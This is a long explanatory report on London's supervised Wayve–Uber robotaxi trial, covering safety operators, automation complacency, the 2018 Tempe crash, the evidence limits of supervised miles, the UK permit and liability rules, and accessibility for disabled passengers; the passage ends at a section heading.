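The safety operator in each Wayve car watches the road, takes over when the software goes wrong and reports problems to Wayve's engineers. The job is hard because people tend to pay less attention to a machine the better it works. Crashes the operator prevents never enter the crash record, which makes the evidence from the London rides harder to interpret. Supervised rides can show fairly quickly that software isn't ready, but they are much weaker evidence that it is ready to drive alone.

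### The job in the London cars

The operators hold their own private hire licences and work as Wayve's safety drivers, according to New Mobility News. TfL checks a minicab driver's health, criminal record and ability to read a map, but not their ability to supervise a neural network, so Wayve has to check that itself.

Wayve's job advert, *Vehicle Safety Operator*, lists the duties as monitoring the AI, responding to all hazards, and giving engineers expert feedback. Operators also drive manually to provide examples for training the software, and they need a full, clean UK driving licence. Simplify's *Vehicle Safety Operator*, an advert with the same wording but no named employer, lists a preference for people with advanced qualifications, such as driving instructors and emergency response drivers, who know London and the Home Counties well. Both adverts describe work on a test fleet, so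 the requirements for the Uber rides may differ a little. Wayve's operational safety managers in Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan report to its *Head of Operational Safety*, a post with a "zero-incident ambition".

The London trips take place under the government's code for trials, as ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Besides a driver who can take control, the law itself requires little more than a roadworthy vehicle and insurance. The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) adds guidance, and a company that ignores it may find this held against it in court. Its main points on operators are these:

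- They should know the system's limits and practise the handover between software and manual control.
- They should look where an ordinary driver would look, and the ban on watching a screen while driving still applies to them.
- The company should guard against fatigue, for example by limiting daily hours and the length of each stint. The code sets no number.
- The company should have a way to monitor operators' awareness and record distraction.
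- The car should log every intervention and its time, and the company should consider a second operator.

The code's web page, the Department for Transport's *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), lists a revision on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", so some details may have changed before the London launch. Neither Uber nor Wayve appears to have published its shift limits or how it checks that operators in London are paying attention.

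On the ride that The Irish Times described, the operator kept his hands in his lap, but a photograph from the same day in the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows an operator with his hands ready to intervene. Keeping hands near the wheel saves a fraction of a second, but most of the delay in a takeover comes from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

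At 20 mph, the limit on many London streets, a car covers about 9 metres a second. If an operator takes two seconds to notice a problem, decide and brake, the car travels about 18 metres before it starts to slow. On a dry road it then takes roughly another 6 metres to stop, making 24 in total. The Highway Code gives a stopping distance of 12 metres for an alert driver at that speed.

Suppose the software normally starts braking 15 metres from a stopped van. An operator who waits to see whether it brakes will take over too late if it doesn't. To be safe, the operator has to take over at least 24 metres from the van, even though the car might have braked in time by itself. A good operator will therefore intervene many times when nothing would have gone wrong. BSI's *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials* (2026), the British standard for such trials, covers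 both emergency takeovers and these proactive ones.

### Why reliable software is hard to watch

Drivers trust automation more as they get used to it. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial in which researchers lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts and filmed them. Ten had a Volvo that could stay in its lane and hold its distance from the car ahead, while the other ten had a Range Rover that could only hold its distance. The researchers looked for signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. At first, the Volvo drivers behaved much the same with the system on or off. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show such signs when using it as they had been at the start.

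A supervising driver can watch the road and still fail to prevent a crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 106 drivers supervise a highly reliable automated car for half an hour in three test-track experiments. Then the car ahead changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the automation didn't respond. The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits, and reminders kept their eyes forward and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking straight at it. After seeing the car drive well, they seem to have expected it to avoid the object.

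Attention also fades when people have not come to trust the system they are watching. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed about one in six double jumps during the first half hour and about one in four after that.

These findings probably overstate the danger in London somewhat. Wayve's operators are trained and paid to watch, and a street full of buses and cyclists holds attention better than a test track or a clock. But operators who supervise the same software for hundreds of hours have far more time to grow confident in it than Victor's drivers did.

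Two seconds is also a reasonable guess for a takeover. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, with results ranging from under one second to almost 20. Many participants were doing something else when an alarm sounded. An operator who is already watching should be quicker, but may get no alarm, because the software can't warn about a cyclist it hasn't detected.

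### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car with an operator in the driver's seat killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo running Uber's own self-driving software, which has no connection with Wayve's. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents.

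The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, on the second lap of an established test route, and was travelling at 45 mph. Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk. The investigators reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's data and a camera that faced the operator:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down towards her phone |
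| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the classification several times and fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, then holds back its response for a second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Starts to slow the car and sounds an alert | Looking ahead |
| 0.02 | Loses control to the operator | Starts to steer left |

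The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which made it much harder to tell that she was walking into the lane. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. Uber deliberately included the one-second delay to prevent needless emergency braking, and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies.

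At 45 mph the car covered about 20 metres a second, so it was roughly 110 metres away when its sensors first detected her. An operator who took two seconds to react and then braked hard could have stopped in about 70 metres. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

The agency gave the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. Tempe police had determined that she was watching the television show *The Voice*, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The investigators ruled out problems with her licence, experience or knowledge of the system, as well as fatigue and intoxication. She was qualified on paper, so a licensing check like TfL's would not have prevented the crash.

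The NTSB called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and found that Uber had done too little about it. Uber could review the video of its operators but rarely did. Before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one. It had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them. Arizona's weak oversight also contributed, as did Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

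Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before the fatal crash, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end bumps, but one car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane, and in another the operator swerved to avoid a head-on collision and hit a parked car. State officials had collected no safety data from the companies.

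After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and kept Volvo's safety systems on. It later sold its self-driving business. Transport Topics reported that the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crash was about testing automated driving in general and "not only about an Uber's test-drive in Arizona".

BSI's *Safety operators in automated vehicle testing and trialling* now gives companies in Britain detailed guidance on operators' responsibilities, skills and training. Some companies also use more people. Oxa has a second worker monitor the system throughout every test, from inside the vehicle or elsewhere. Reporters who rode in the London cars described only one operator. One may be enough on slow, busy streets with a good attention monitor, but Uber went from two operators to one in Arizona, so it is reasonable to ask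 both companies what they do in place of a second operator.

### What supervised miles can prove

A supervised car crashes when the software makes a dangerous error and the operator fails to catch it. Two very different pieces of software can therefore have the same crash record. Suppose that every uncaught error causes a crash, and that operators become less alert as errors become rarer:

| Per million miles | Weaker software | Better software |
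|---|---|---|
| Dangerous errors | 100 | 10 |
| Share the operator catches | 99% | 90% |
| Crashes prevented | 99 | 9 |
| Crashes with an operator | 1 | 1 |
| Crashes without one | 100 | 10 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a crash-free year in London would reveal little about driverless rides. The number of crashes the operators prevented would be much more informative, but nobody can observe it directly.

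The number of interventions is a poor measure of how safely the car would drive without an operator. It includes takeovers that prevented no harm, and it leaves out mistakes that the operator didn't notice and that were harmless only because the road happened to be empty.

Engineers can estimate which interventions mattered by replaying them in a simulator. They load the car's recording from just before the takeover, remove the operator's input and let the same version of the software keep driving. The other road users, also simulated, respond to what the car does. If the simulated car hits something, the engineers estimate the speed of the impact and the likely injuries. Replaying thousands of interventions this way identifies the few that prevented a collision.

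Waymo published results of this kind in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), by Schwall and colleagues. The paper covers 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, nearly all with an operator on board. Waymo's cars were in 18 real collisions or minor contacts, and the replays produced another 29 that would have happened if the operators had not stepped in. The real contacts alone work out to one every 340,000 miles, or one every 130,000 with the simulated ones included.

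The replays depend on guesses about how other people would react. Whether a simulated car hits a cyclist may depend on whether the model makes her brake, swerve or carry on, and the company usually builds the model itself. Replays of known failures can also make new software look better than it is. After the Tempe crash, Uber told investigators that its revised software would have detected Herzberg about 88 metres away and started braking four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). That was useful to know, but engineers who have studied a crash in detail ought to be able to prevent that one. Replays are better evidence when they include failures that nobody used to improve the software.

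Wayve has the tools for such replays, including GAIA-3, but it doesn't appear to have published results for London. Even if it did, the first year's driving would be too little to show that the software causes as few injury collisions as an average British vehicle. Fifteen cars might drive 820,000 miles in that year. If they had no collisions, and the replays showed that operators had prevented none, this would show with 95% confidence only that the software causes fewer than one collision every 270,000 miles or so. An average British vehicle goes 1.8 million miles between injury collisions.

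A bad result would be much more decisive. If the operators prevented ten collisions that would have injured someone, or one every 82,000 miles, the software would plainly not be ready. Wayve could also use its logs to count problems that don't involve collisions, such as the hesitations that worried the London Assembly Transport Committee, provided its operators give the car time to recover before taking over. The Next Web points out that supervised rides can't demonstrate the lower running costs of a car with no driver.

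### Why companies' intervention rates don't compare

Companies decide for themselves what counts as an intervention, and their choice can greatly change the reported rate. When Apple tested self-driving cars in California, it at first counted every takeover, and its cars averaged about one a mile. In mid-2018 it began to count only "important" ones, and the average fell to about one every 2,000 miles, a change too large and sudden to have come from better cars alone.

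Intervention rates also depend on operators' instructions. A company that tells its operators to take over at the first doubt will have a worse rate than one that tells them to wait, even though its trial may be safer. If London officials judged applicants by their raw intervention rates, they would reward companies for making operators wait, even though the stopping distances above leave little time to spare. The rates also depend on the roads. A car that needs help once every 50 miles in Holborn may drive better than one that needs it once every 500 miles on a suburban dual carriageway.

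Comparing a company with its own past is more useful, as long as the definition, instructions and streets stay the same. If Wayve's operators prevented one collision every 10,000 miles in September and one every 40,000 by the following summer, the software would almost certainly have improved. But a falling rate could also mean that the operators had come to trust the software too much and were missing more of its mistakes. Wayve would need to check for that by reviewing near misses in which nobody took over.

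### Khastgir's case for a gradual start

Warwick researcher Siddartha Khastgir welcomed the supervised launch. He argues that companies and officials can regulate or refine only what they already understand, and that real learning "ultimately comes from real-world deployment" (University of Warwick, *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments on self-driving*). Supervised rides let them learn under controlled conditions. He calls supervision "an essential backstop" and expects the rides to show how the cars behave around pedestrians and cyclists. He wants the lessons to shape the later introduction of driverless cars.

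Supervised rides are a good way to gather some of the evidence from London that the Transport Committee demanded, because they don't ask Londoners to accept the full risk of the software's mistakes. An earlier UK Parliament report also favoured "a cautious, gradual approach", though it wanted the technology only in "well-defined and appropriate contexts". The London service is less cautious about where it operates, since it covers almost the whole city.

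Khastgir also says his group has experimental evidence that first-hand experience is the best way to build trust in the technology. That is probably true, but passengers on these rides are learning to trust a car with a trained person at the wheel. Some may go on to trust a driverless car before there is good evidence that it is safe, much as the Volvo drivers in Massachusetts relaxed after a month.

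The main limit of his argument is that a company can add cars and streets gradually, but each car loses its backstop all at once when the operator leaves. In the invented example above, removing the operator raises the number of crashes tenfold for the better software and a hundredfold for the weaker. Wayve could reduce the risk by first removing operators from a few cars, at low speeds and on streets where replays had shown they were almost never needed, and keeping them everywhere else. To choose those streets well, it would need operators who had stayed alert and whose interventions had been honestly recorded.

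## Who decides when the cars may run without an operator

Uber and Wayve can take the operators out of their London cars only if the government and TfL both agree. The government approves the car and issues a permit for the service. TfL can block the permit by refusing consent, but it has little power over driverless cars once they are on the road. The Mayor wants TfL to have more. In mid-October 2026, five months after the permit scheme opened, no company had applied.

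### Why today's cars need a licensed driver

In August TfL granted private hire licences to up to 15 of Wayve's Fords for a one-year trial, according to TaxiPoint's *TfL robocab trial gains cautious backing*. On 28 September TfL described the decision more narrowly, saying it had cleared modifications to the cars, EconoTimes reported. Anyone who alters a licensed minicab needs TfL's approval, and TfL must be satisfied that the change adds no risk for the travelling public, a spokesperson said in *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. TfL assessed the cars with a licensed driver aboard, so its clearance doesn't mean it thinks the software can drive alone.

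TfL has a lot of control over a supervised service. It licenses the car, the driver and the company that takes the bookings, and it could limit the trial to 15 cars and one year. TfL alone could not impose either limit on a driverless service.

Private hire rules require a licensed person in the driver's seat, however good the software is. Andy Lord, TfL's commissioner, told the London Assembly in March that no driverless vehicle could meet the licensing requirements, according to TaxiPoint's *No autonomous vehicles currently meet TfL taxi and private hire licensing standards*. To run without drivers, Uber and Wayve would also have to convince government engineers that the software is safe unsupervised, which no company had yet done for a London service. The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026) is therefore only half right to conclude that the driver's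 presence "tells you about the paperwork rather than the performance".

Uber and Wayve could also have applied for the new government permit and kept their operators, because the scheme covers trials with a driver aboard. But they would then have had to deal with a second authority for little benefit, since the operators would still have needed taxi or private hire licences.

### The permit, step by step

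An Automated Passenger Services (APS) permit lets a company carry passengers without an operator. The scheme opened on 15 May 2026, when Part 5 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 came into force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force* (2026). *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, which took effect the same day, set out the detailed rules.

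The permit is for the service, and the car needs approvals of its own. The law firm Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads* (2026) calls this a "multi-layered approvals pathway". For a company such as Wayve, the steps are as follows, though some can overlap:

1. **Early talks.** The company discusses its plans with the DVSA, which handles the permits, and with the Vehicle Certification Agency (VCA), which assesses the cars. The government also advises it to approach TfL at this stage.
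2. **Vehicle approval and registration.** The car has to meet ordinary construction standards. A Ford with a steering wheel and pedals should manage this, but a pod designed without them probably can't under the present rules.
3. **Tests of the driving system.** The VCA audits how the company manages safety, examines its safety case and runs spot tests on roads, on tracks and in simulation. The software must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
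4. **A special order and listing.** A vehicle special order exempts the car from rules it can't obey, such as the ban on leaving a vehicle unattended. The Transport Secretary also lists the car as able to drive itself safely, possibly only on certain streets or in certain weather.
5. **Application to the DVSA.** The company submits its operating area, finances, insurance, staffing and plans for when something goes wrong. There is no fee for now.
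6. **Consultation.** The DVSA consults the emergency services and highway authorities that the service is likely to affect substantially. Their objections can lead to delay, extra conditions or refusal.
7. **TfL's consent.** The DVSA asks TfL for a yes or a no.
8. **The decision.** If TfL agrees, the DVSA decides whether to grant the permit and on what conditions.

Most of these requirements come from the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026). A company must tell the VCA about certain software changes before making them, and officials decide case by case which changes count. This condition matters particularly to Wayve because it updates its models every month. A strict reading could slow Wayve down considerably, but a loose one could let the cars run on software quite unlike the version the VCA tested.

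TfL has six weeks to answer the consent request, counting the day the DVSA makes it. If TfL misses the deadline or refuses without giving written reasons, it legally counts as having consented.

TfL cannot attach conditions to its consent. If a company asks for 200 cars and TfL would accept only 50, TfL has to persuade the company to change its application before the formal request arrives, or else refuse. The government's guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), suggests that local authorities consider local transport policy, the number of cars, the hours of service and what the cars do between trips. National agencies assess whether the cars can drive safely, so local authorities do not have to.

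The Act does not list the reasons for which TfL may refuse, and it gives the company no specific right of appeal. A company could presumably still challenge an unreasonable refusal in court, but TfL has wide discretion.

A permit can last up to five years, the same maximum as a private hire operator's licence. The first ones will run for only about 12 to 18 months, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). In the department's consultation, 86 of the 137 people and organisations who answered the question supported shorter permits at first. A holder can apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. The regulations' renewal rules don't mention TfL, so it is unclear whether TfL would have another say.

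Once the service is running, the company must report to the DVSA, within 24 hours, any collision and any dangerous occurrence that harmed nobody but could have led to a collision. This comes close to the near-miss reporting that Jack Stilgoe wanted, but the reports go to the DVSA, and TfL has no general right to the data. Ministers may release facts about safety incidents if they think it is in the public interest.

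The Transport Secretary can change, suspend or withdraw a permit against the company's wishes for many reasons, including a breach of its conditions, serious or repeated traffic infractions, serious safety concerns, repeated disruption to traffic and unacceptable delay to an emergency crew. In an urgent case, the minister can suspend the permit immediately and hear objections afterwards.

### What TfL can do after it has consented

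TfL keeps somewhat more power than Christina Calderato, its director of strategy, suggested when she told the Assembly that it has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street", as Wright reported. If a permit holder asks to change its permit, the DVSA needs TfL's consent again. For instance, if TfL consents to 30 cars and the company later wants 60, TfL gets another six weeks to decide and can refuse. TfL can therefore already limit the growth of each company's fleet, although it can't shrink a fleet it has agreed to.

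TfL has much less power when a service goes wrong. If driverless cars kept stopping in a bus lane, TfL could complain to the DVSA, which could restrict the service, and the police or the local authority could issue ordinary penalties. Before restricting the service, the DVSA would normally have to notify TfL and consider its comments, but it wouldn't have to follow them. If the DVSA decided to do nothing, TfL could not suspend the permit itself.

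The regulations give TfL only limited help in enforcing the terms it negotiates in exchange for its consent. The minister can act against a company that breaks an undertaking it gave to the minister, or whose application contained an important statement about its plans that turned out to be wrong. The minister might not be able to act on a promise made only to TfL, such as keeping cars away from a congested junction. TfL would be wise to insist that companies put such promises in their applications to the DVSA, though even then only the minister could punish a company for breaking them.

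TfL's consent is also required only for passenger services. Lord pointed out that a company could use driverless cars to deliver food or shopping in London without TfL's approval.

### Who is liable after a crash

The safety operator currently has the same legal responsibility as any other driver. If Wayve's software runs a red light and the operator fails to stop it, the police can hold the operator responsible. The rule makes clear who must watch the road, but it is harsh on a person who may have had two seconds to notice the error and brake.

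On a permitted driverless ride, nobody in the car is responsible for the driving. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer liable for an accident that a listed car causes while driving itself.

| | Supervised ride today | Driverless ride during the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the driving | The safety operator | No one in the car |
| Who normally pays an injured person | The motor insurer, if the operator was negligent | The car's insurer, if the car caused the accident while driving itself |
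| After a traffic offence | The police can pursue the operator | Fines can go to the car's registered keeper, and the minister can act against the permit |

An injured person could be better off under the driverless rule. Suppose one of today's cars swerves into a cyclist so suddenly that no operator could have prevented it. The cyclist may struggle to prove the operator was negligent, and might have to bring a more complicated claim against Wayve or Uber. The 2018 Act wouldn't help, because a car that needs someone to monitor it doesn't legally count as driving itself. If a listed driverless car did the same thing, the cyclist could claim directly from its insurer, which could then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

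Criminal responsibility is less settled during the pilot. A driverless car can't commit careless driving, so the regulations allow the minister to count its behaviour against the permit if the same behaviour would have been an offence with a person in control. Ministers can also pass a company's data to the police or the Health and Safety Executive for a criminal investigation. Civil penalties for the companies will come only with the rest of the 2024 Act.

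### Whether companies may call the cars "self-driving"

Part 4 of the 2024 Act allows ministers to reserve terms such as "self-driving" for vehicles the government has authorised. It also makes it an offence for a business to market other vehicles in a way that could confuse people about whether they need to watch the road. These limits are probably not yet in force. The May 2026 regulations brought in Part 5, and the government expects the remaining provisions to take effect in late 2027.

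For now, Uber and Wayve have to follow ordinary consumer law, which bans misleading advertising. Their phrase "supervised autonomous" makes the operator's role fairly clear, but they might have to stop using it, depending on which words ministers reserve.

Under Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a permit holder commits an infringement if it leads passengers to think that a service is running under its permit when the permit could not cover it. This rule does not affect Uber and Wayve's present service, because neither company holds a permit.

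### The dispute between TfL and the Department for Transport

Lord warned the Assembly in March that the DfT could end up with more control over driverless cars than TfL. He wanted TfL to be able to enforce rules against commercial services and recover the cost of doing so. At the same session, Seb Dance, the deputy mayor for transport, said any driverless passenger service would have to come under TfL's existing taxi and private hire scheme. Under the 2024 Act, however, taxi and private hire law does not apply to a service running under a permit. Dance may have misunderstood the new arrangement, which was still two months from taking effect.

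Caroline Russell said the government had "stepped in on London's devolved powers". Her committee regards the present scheme as an interim arrangement for small trials, and wants TfL to take over the permits and set fleet limits. According to EconoTimes, the Guardian reported on 1 November that Mayor Sadiq Khan is also lobbying for more powers over the cars and has raised the possibility of a cap. He gave no number or timetable.

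The DfT replies that no permit can go ahead in London without TfL's consent, and that Parliament examined this requirement before passing it. BusinessLDN also calls the role of the Mayor and TfL "decisive", which is true when admitting a company but much less so when removing one.

The department has several reasons for running the scheme nationally. The VCA has more than 40 years' experience of approving vehicles, and the DVSA already monitors lorries and buses. A single assessment of the software also means that a company doesn't have to prove to every council that its cars can, for example, recognise a red light. Ministers also think that a single legal route will make companies more confident about investing, and that early services will help the government write the permanent rules. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* that the scheme would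 support economic growth.

These are good reasons for national control of vehicle safety, but less convincing ones for national control of how many taxis operate in London or where they wait for passengers. A national agency could approve the car and TfL could license the service, much as the government approves a new Ford and TfL then decides whether it can be used as a minicab.

The DfT's own plans go some way in this direction. According to its guidance, the department expects permits eventually to deal mostly with passenger matters such as accessibility and punctuality, while other parts of the Act cover vehicle safety. The permit would then be much more like an ordinary taxi licence. The government has also left permits for taxi-like services in Scotland and Wales to ministers there, even though London has more people than the two countries combined. It evidently thinks different authorities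 can issue permits without endangering a common safety standard for the cars.

The DfT is still reasonably worried about divided control. Many English councils license taxis, and few could supervise a robotaxi company properly. Operators could also face different data rules and fleet limits in every city, as techUK fears. Giving the power only to large authorities such as TfL would reduce this problem, but companies would still have to deal with several of them.

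Waymo has responded to TfL's veto by trying to win its support. In "Vision for London", a document published in September, the company said it was "ready to work with London to earn its consent", Wright reported. Until TfL consents, a company has a strong reason to offer data, limits on its operating area or a slow start. After that, TfL's main leverage is that the company will need its agreement again to add cars. A company that wants to grow from 50 cars to 1,000 would therefore have good reason to keep its promises, but one content with its current fleet would have much less.

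### Why no driverless service opened in 2026

On 10 June 2025 the government brought the permit scheme forward from the second half of 2027 to spring 2026. It consulted from July to September and received 169 responses. Guidance for applicants came out on 31 March 2026, the minister signed the regulations on 20 April, and the scheme opened on 15 May. Four days later a House of Lords committee drew the regulations to the House's special attention, according to UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* (2026).

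These dates alone explain why no driverless service opened in the spring. A company that applied on the first day would have needed audits, tests, consultation and up to six weeks for TfL's answer, which would have taken it into summer. Anonymous sources in the Financial Times blamed TfL, saying it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed.

TfL was slow to publish its guidance, which the law doesn't require. A company could have applied without it, and TfL would still have had only six weeks to respond, but the company risked refusal for reasons it hadn't known about. TfL sources told the Local Democracy Reporting Service that guidance would follow "shortly". In October the London Assembly Transport Committee found that TfL had still not given a date, and TfL appears not to have published the guidance by early December.

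Stonham (2026), in *Khan and Alexander face standoff over Robotaxi approval in London*, described mounting tension in late April between a government hurrying to launch services and a transport authority that said no existing car met its licensing standards. Kersley attributes the delay to infighting at TfL, the limits of the technology and a power struggle at City Hall involving the Green Party. The limits of the technology are easy to overlook in a dispute about powers, but a company certain that its cars could pass the VCA's tests could have applied in May and left TfL to explain any refusal in writing.

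The change of prime minister may also have slowed progress. Wright, citing the Financial Times, writes that Keir Starmer's government was enthusiastic about robotaxis, while Andy Burnham's team "seems to have been uneasy" about the pace. This is evidence of unease, not of an announced change in policy. Wright also expects the committee's case for local control to appeal to Burnham, who favours devolution.

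Accounts conflict on whether any company had applied to run a pilot. In July techUK referred to pilot applications "now under consideration" and expected services before the end of the year. In mid-October Wright reported that none of the three likely operators (Wayve with Uber, Waymo, and Freenow with Baidu) had formally applied to the DVSA. techUK may have meant preliminary talks, or applications to the VCA for approval of the cars. No application to the DVSA appears to have become public by early December, though a company could have applied without announcing it.

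### What has to happen before a driverless launch

Uber and Wayve have yet to complete most of the process. Wayve would have to persuade the VCA that its software needs no supervision, and the Transport Secretary would have to list the cars. Uber or Wayve would then need an APS permit, with TfL's consent to the proposed fleet and area. In August Russell said she would not expect TfL to consent to fully autonomous operation "at this stage", because her committee still had questions about protecting passengers. Her view doesn't bind TfL, but TfL is considering the committee's recommendations as it writes its guidance.

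Even a company that applied in January 2027 would be unlikely to carry passengers in driverless cars before spring. Freenow and Baidu, which have tested cars with safety operators in the borough of Brent since 28 July, expect to offer public rides in 2027 but haven't said whether the rides will be driverless.

The full regime is due in the second half of 2027 and will divide the responsibilities more clearly. An "authorised self-driving entity", usually the developer or manufacturer, will have to ensure that the car keeps meeting the safety standard. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator" will oversee journeys with nobody in the driving seat and deal with breakdowns and other problems. The holder of the APS permit will be responsible for the passenger service. In London, Wayve could take the first role and Uber the other two, though the companies don't appear to have said how they would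 divide them. The government expects to bar no-user-in-charge operators from carrying passengers without an APS permit, which would in effect make the permit compulsory.

The new regime also depends on the final statement of safety principles, so it will probably be delayed if Parliament approves the statement late. TfL's one-year clearance runs out around August 2027. If Uber and Wayve have no driverless permit by then, they will need a new decision from TfL to continue even the supervised service.

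## Disabled access, passenger protection and emergencies without a driver

A minicab driver does several jobs besides driving, and something else will have to do them once Uber and Wayve's safety operators leave. Blind passengers could benefit from a car with no driver, but wheelchair users probably won't, at least with the cars now on trial. A passenger who falls ill, or an ambulance crew that needs a car to move, would often depend on remote staff, and the companies have said little about how that would work in London.

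| What a driver does | What could do it in a driverless car |
|---|---|
| Helps a passenger find the car and get in | The phone app, or staff at the kerb |
| Loads a wheelchair and secures it | A vehicle with an automatic ramp and fastenings, or a separate service with human drivers |
| Notices that a passenger is ill | Cabin cameras, and someone to check what they show |
| Notices that a passenger is frightened or under someone's control | A help button, if the passenger can press it |
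| Obeys a police officer's gesture | The driving software, with remote staff as a backup |

### Wheelchairs

According to the London Assembly Transport Committee, the self-driving cars on trial in London are not wheelchair accessible, and under the current proposal they would have no driver to help older or disabled people get in. Someone who can move from a wheelchair to a car seat may still need help folding the chair and lifting it into the boot, which today's safety operators could presumably provide.

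Uber has carried passengers seated in their wheelchairs, but with human drivers. According to ITPro's *Uber launches fleet of wheelchair-accessible cars in London*, the vehicles had a rear ramp, a winch, restraints and room for one companion, and Uber worked with charities to train the drivers. Automating the ramp is ordinary engineering, but fastening the chair so that it can't roll or tip in a crash is harder because chairs vary so much in shape. Joseph Wilk, an artist and programmer who works on disability and technology, visited driverless research labs in Bristol and was surprised how little thought they had given to getting a wheelchair into the vehicle (Giles, 2026, *'Driverless cars don't see disabled people as people'*).

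The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't require vehicles operating under a permit to be wheelchair accessible. Ordinary minicabs don't have to be either, though all London black cabs do. The Act does require ministers deciding on a permit to consider whether granting it is likely to improve understanding of how to design and run driverless services for older and disabled passengers. The permit holder must also publish reports on what it does to meet those passengers' needs and to safeguard passengers generally.

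TfL could ask for more before it consents to a permit. BusinessLDN asked for verifiable accessibility standards, and the most obvious one would be a minimum share of accessible cars. That alone would not give wheelchair users an equal service. If 5% of a fleet were accessible and the idle cars were spread randomly around the city, the nearest accessible car would be, on average, about four and a half times (the square root of 20) as far away as the nearest car of any kind. A better standard would limit how much longer wheelchair users wait than other passengers, and Uber could meet it partly with human-driven vehicles.

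### Blind passengers and guide dogs

The companies have a stronger case on blind passengers. Waymo argues that guide dog users still face refusals in private hire vehicles, and that people with poor sight struggle to find the right car on a busy street. Refusing a guide dog is already illegal unless the driver has a medical exemption, but it still happens. Rensa Gaunt of Inclusion London, a disabled people's organisation, told Giles that such refusals leave passengers stranded and that removing the risk is "an exciting prospect".

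Rua-Mae Williams, who studies technology and disability at Purdue University in Indiana, questions whether companies would guarantee that they would accept guide dogs. Remote staff could in principle refuse one, for instance by cancelling the ride after a camera detected an animal. But the company would have a record of the cancellation, which would make the refusal much easier to prove than one by a driver who sees the dog and drives past.

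Finding the car could get harder without a driver. Gaunt points out that many disabled people rely on drivers to help them reach the taxi safely, and fears that this help will disappear as it has on trains where operators cut staff. A driver can call out a blind passenger's name, but without one the app would have to guide the passenger to the door, and the car would have to stop somewhere that made this possible. Passengers in Wayve's cars can already unlock the doors and start the trip from the Uber app, so a blind passenger may be able to use a phone's screen reader instead of the car's touchscreen. Neither company appears to have explained how a blind passenger would find the car.

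Waymo has done more in public on accessibility. It has set up a network of organisations that will help with research and test its products. It also took British accessibility experts for rides in America, including Robin Spinks, who is blind and, according to Waymo, had always dreamed of travelling independently in a vehicle. Waymo chose whose story to publish, but this independence is a real benefit that no human-driven taxi can offer.

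Williams accepts that driverless cars improve access in some ways, but argues that they do so only because cities have failed to make public transport accessible. Williams calls the companies' appeal to disabled people's needs a "disability diversion". Williams also acknowledges that even with accessible buses, some people would still need a taxi to get to the stop.

Driverless cars may also pose a risk to disabled people outside them. Wilk says, without giving figures, that the cars often mistake wheelchairs for bicycles, which could matter because a wheelchair, unlike a bicycle, can turn on the spot. The criticism applies less to Wayve's network, which doesn't have to label each object, than to systems that do. Wayve's software could still misjudge a wheelchair user's movements if its training drives included few wheelchair users. Engineers could check for that on a test track.

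### A passenger who is being followed

A woman taking a driverless car home at one in the morning might notice that the same moped has been behind her for ten minutes. A driver could skip her street and head for a police station. Without a driver, she has to ring 999 or press a help button. The police can't redirect the car. The company's staff may be able to, but they then have to call the police. The company needs to decide in advance which call comes first, and how to connect the two so that she doesn't have to explain everything twice.

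It also has to decide where the car may stop. A button that makes the car pull over is useful to someone who feels sick, but it could put this passenger in more danger. Because the car is cautious, a man can also hold it in place by stepping in front of it, whereas a human driver might reverse or edge around him. Remote staff could help by keeping the doors locked, talking to her and giving the police her exact position, but these measures would not get her away.

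### A passenger who falls ill

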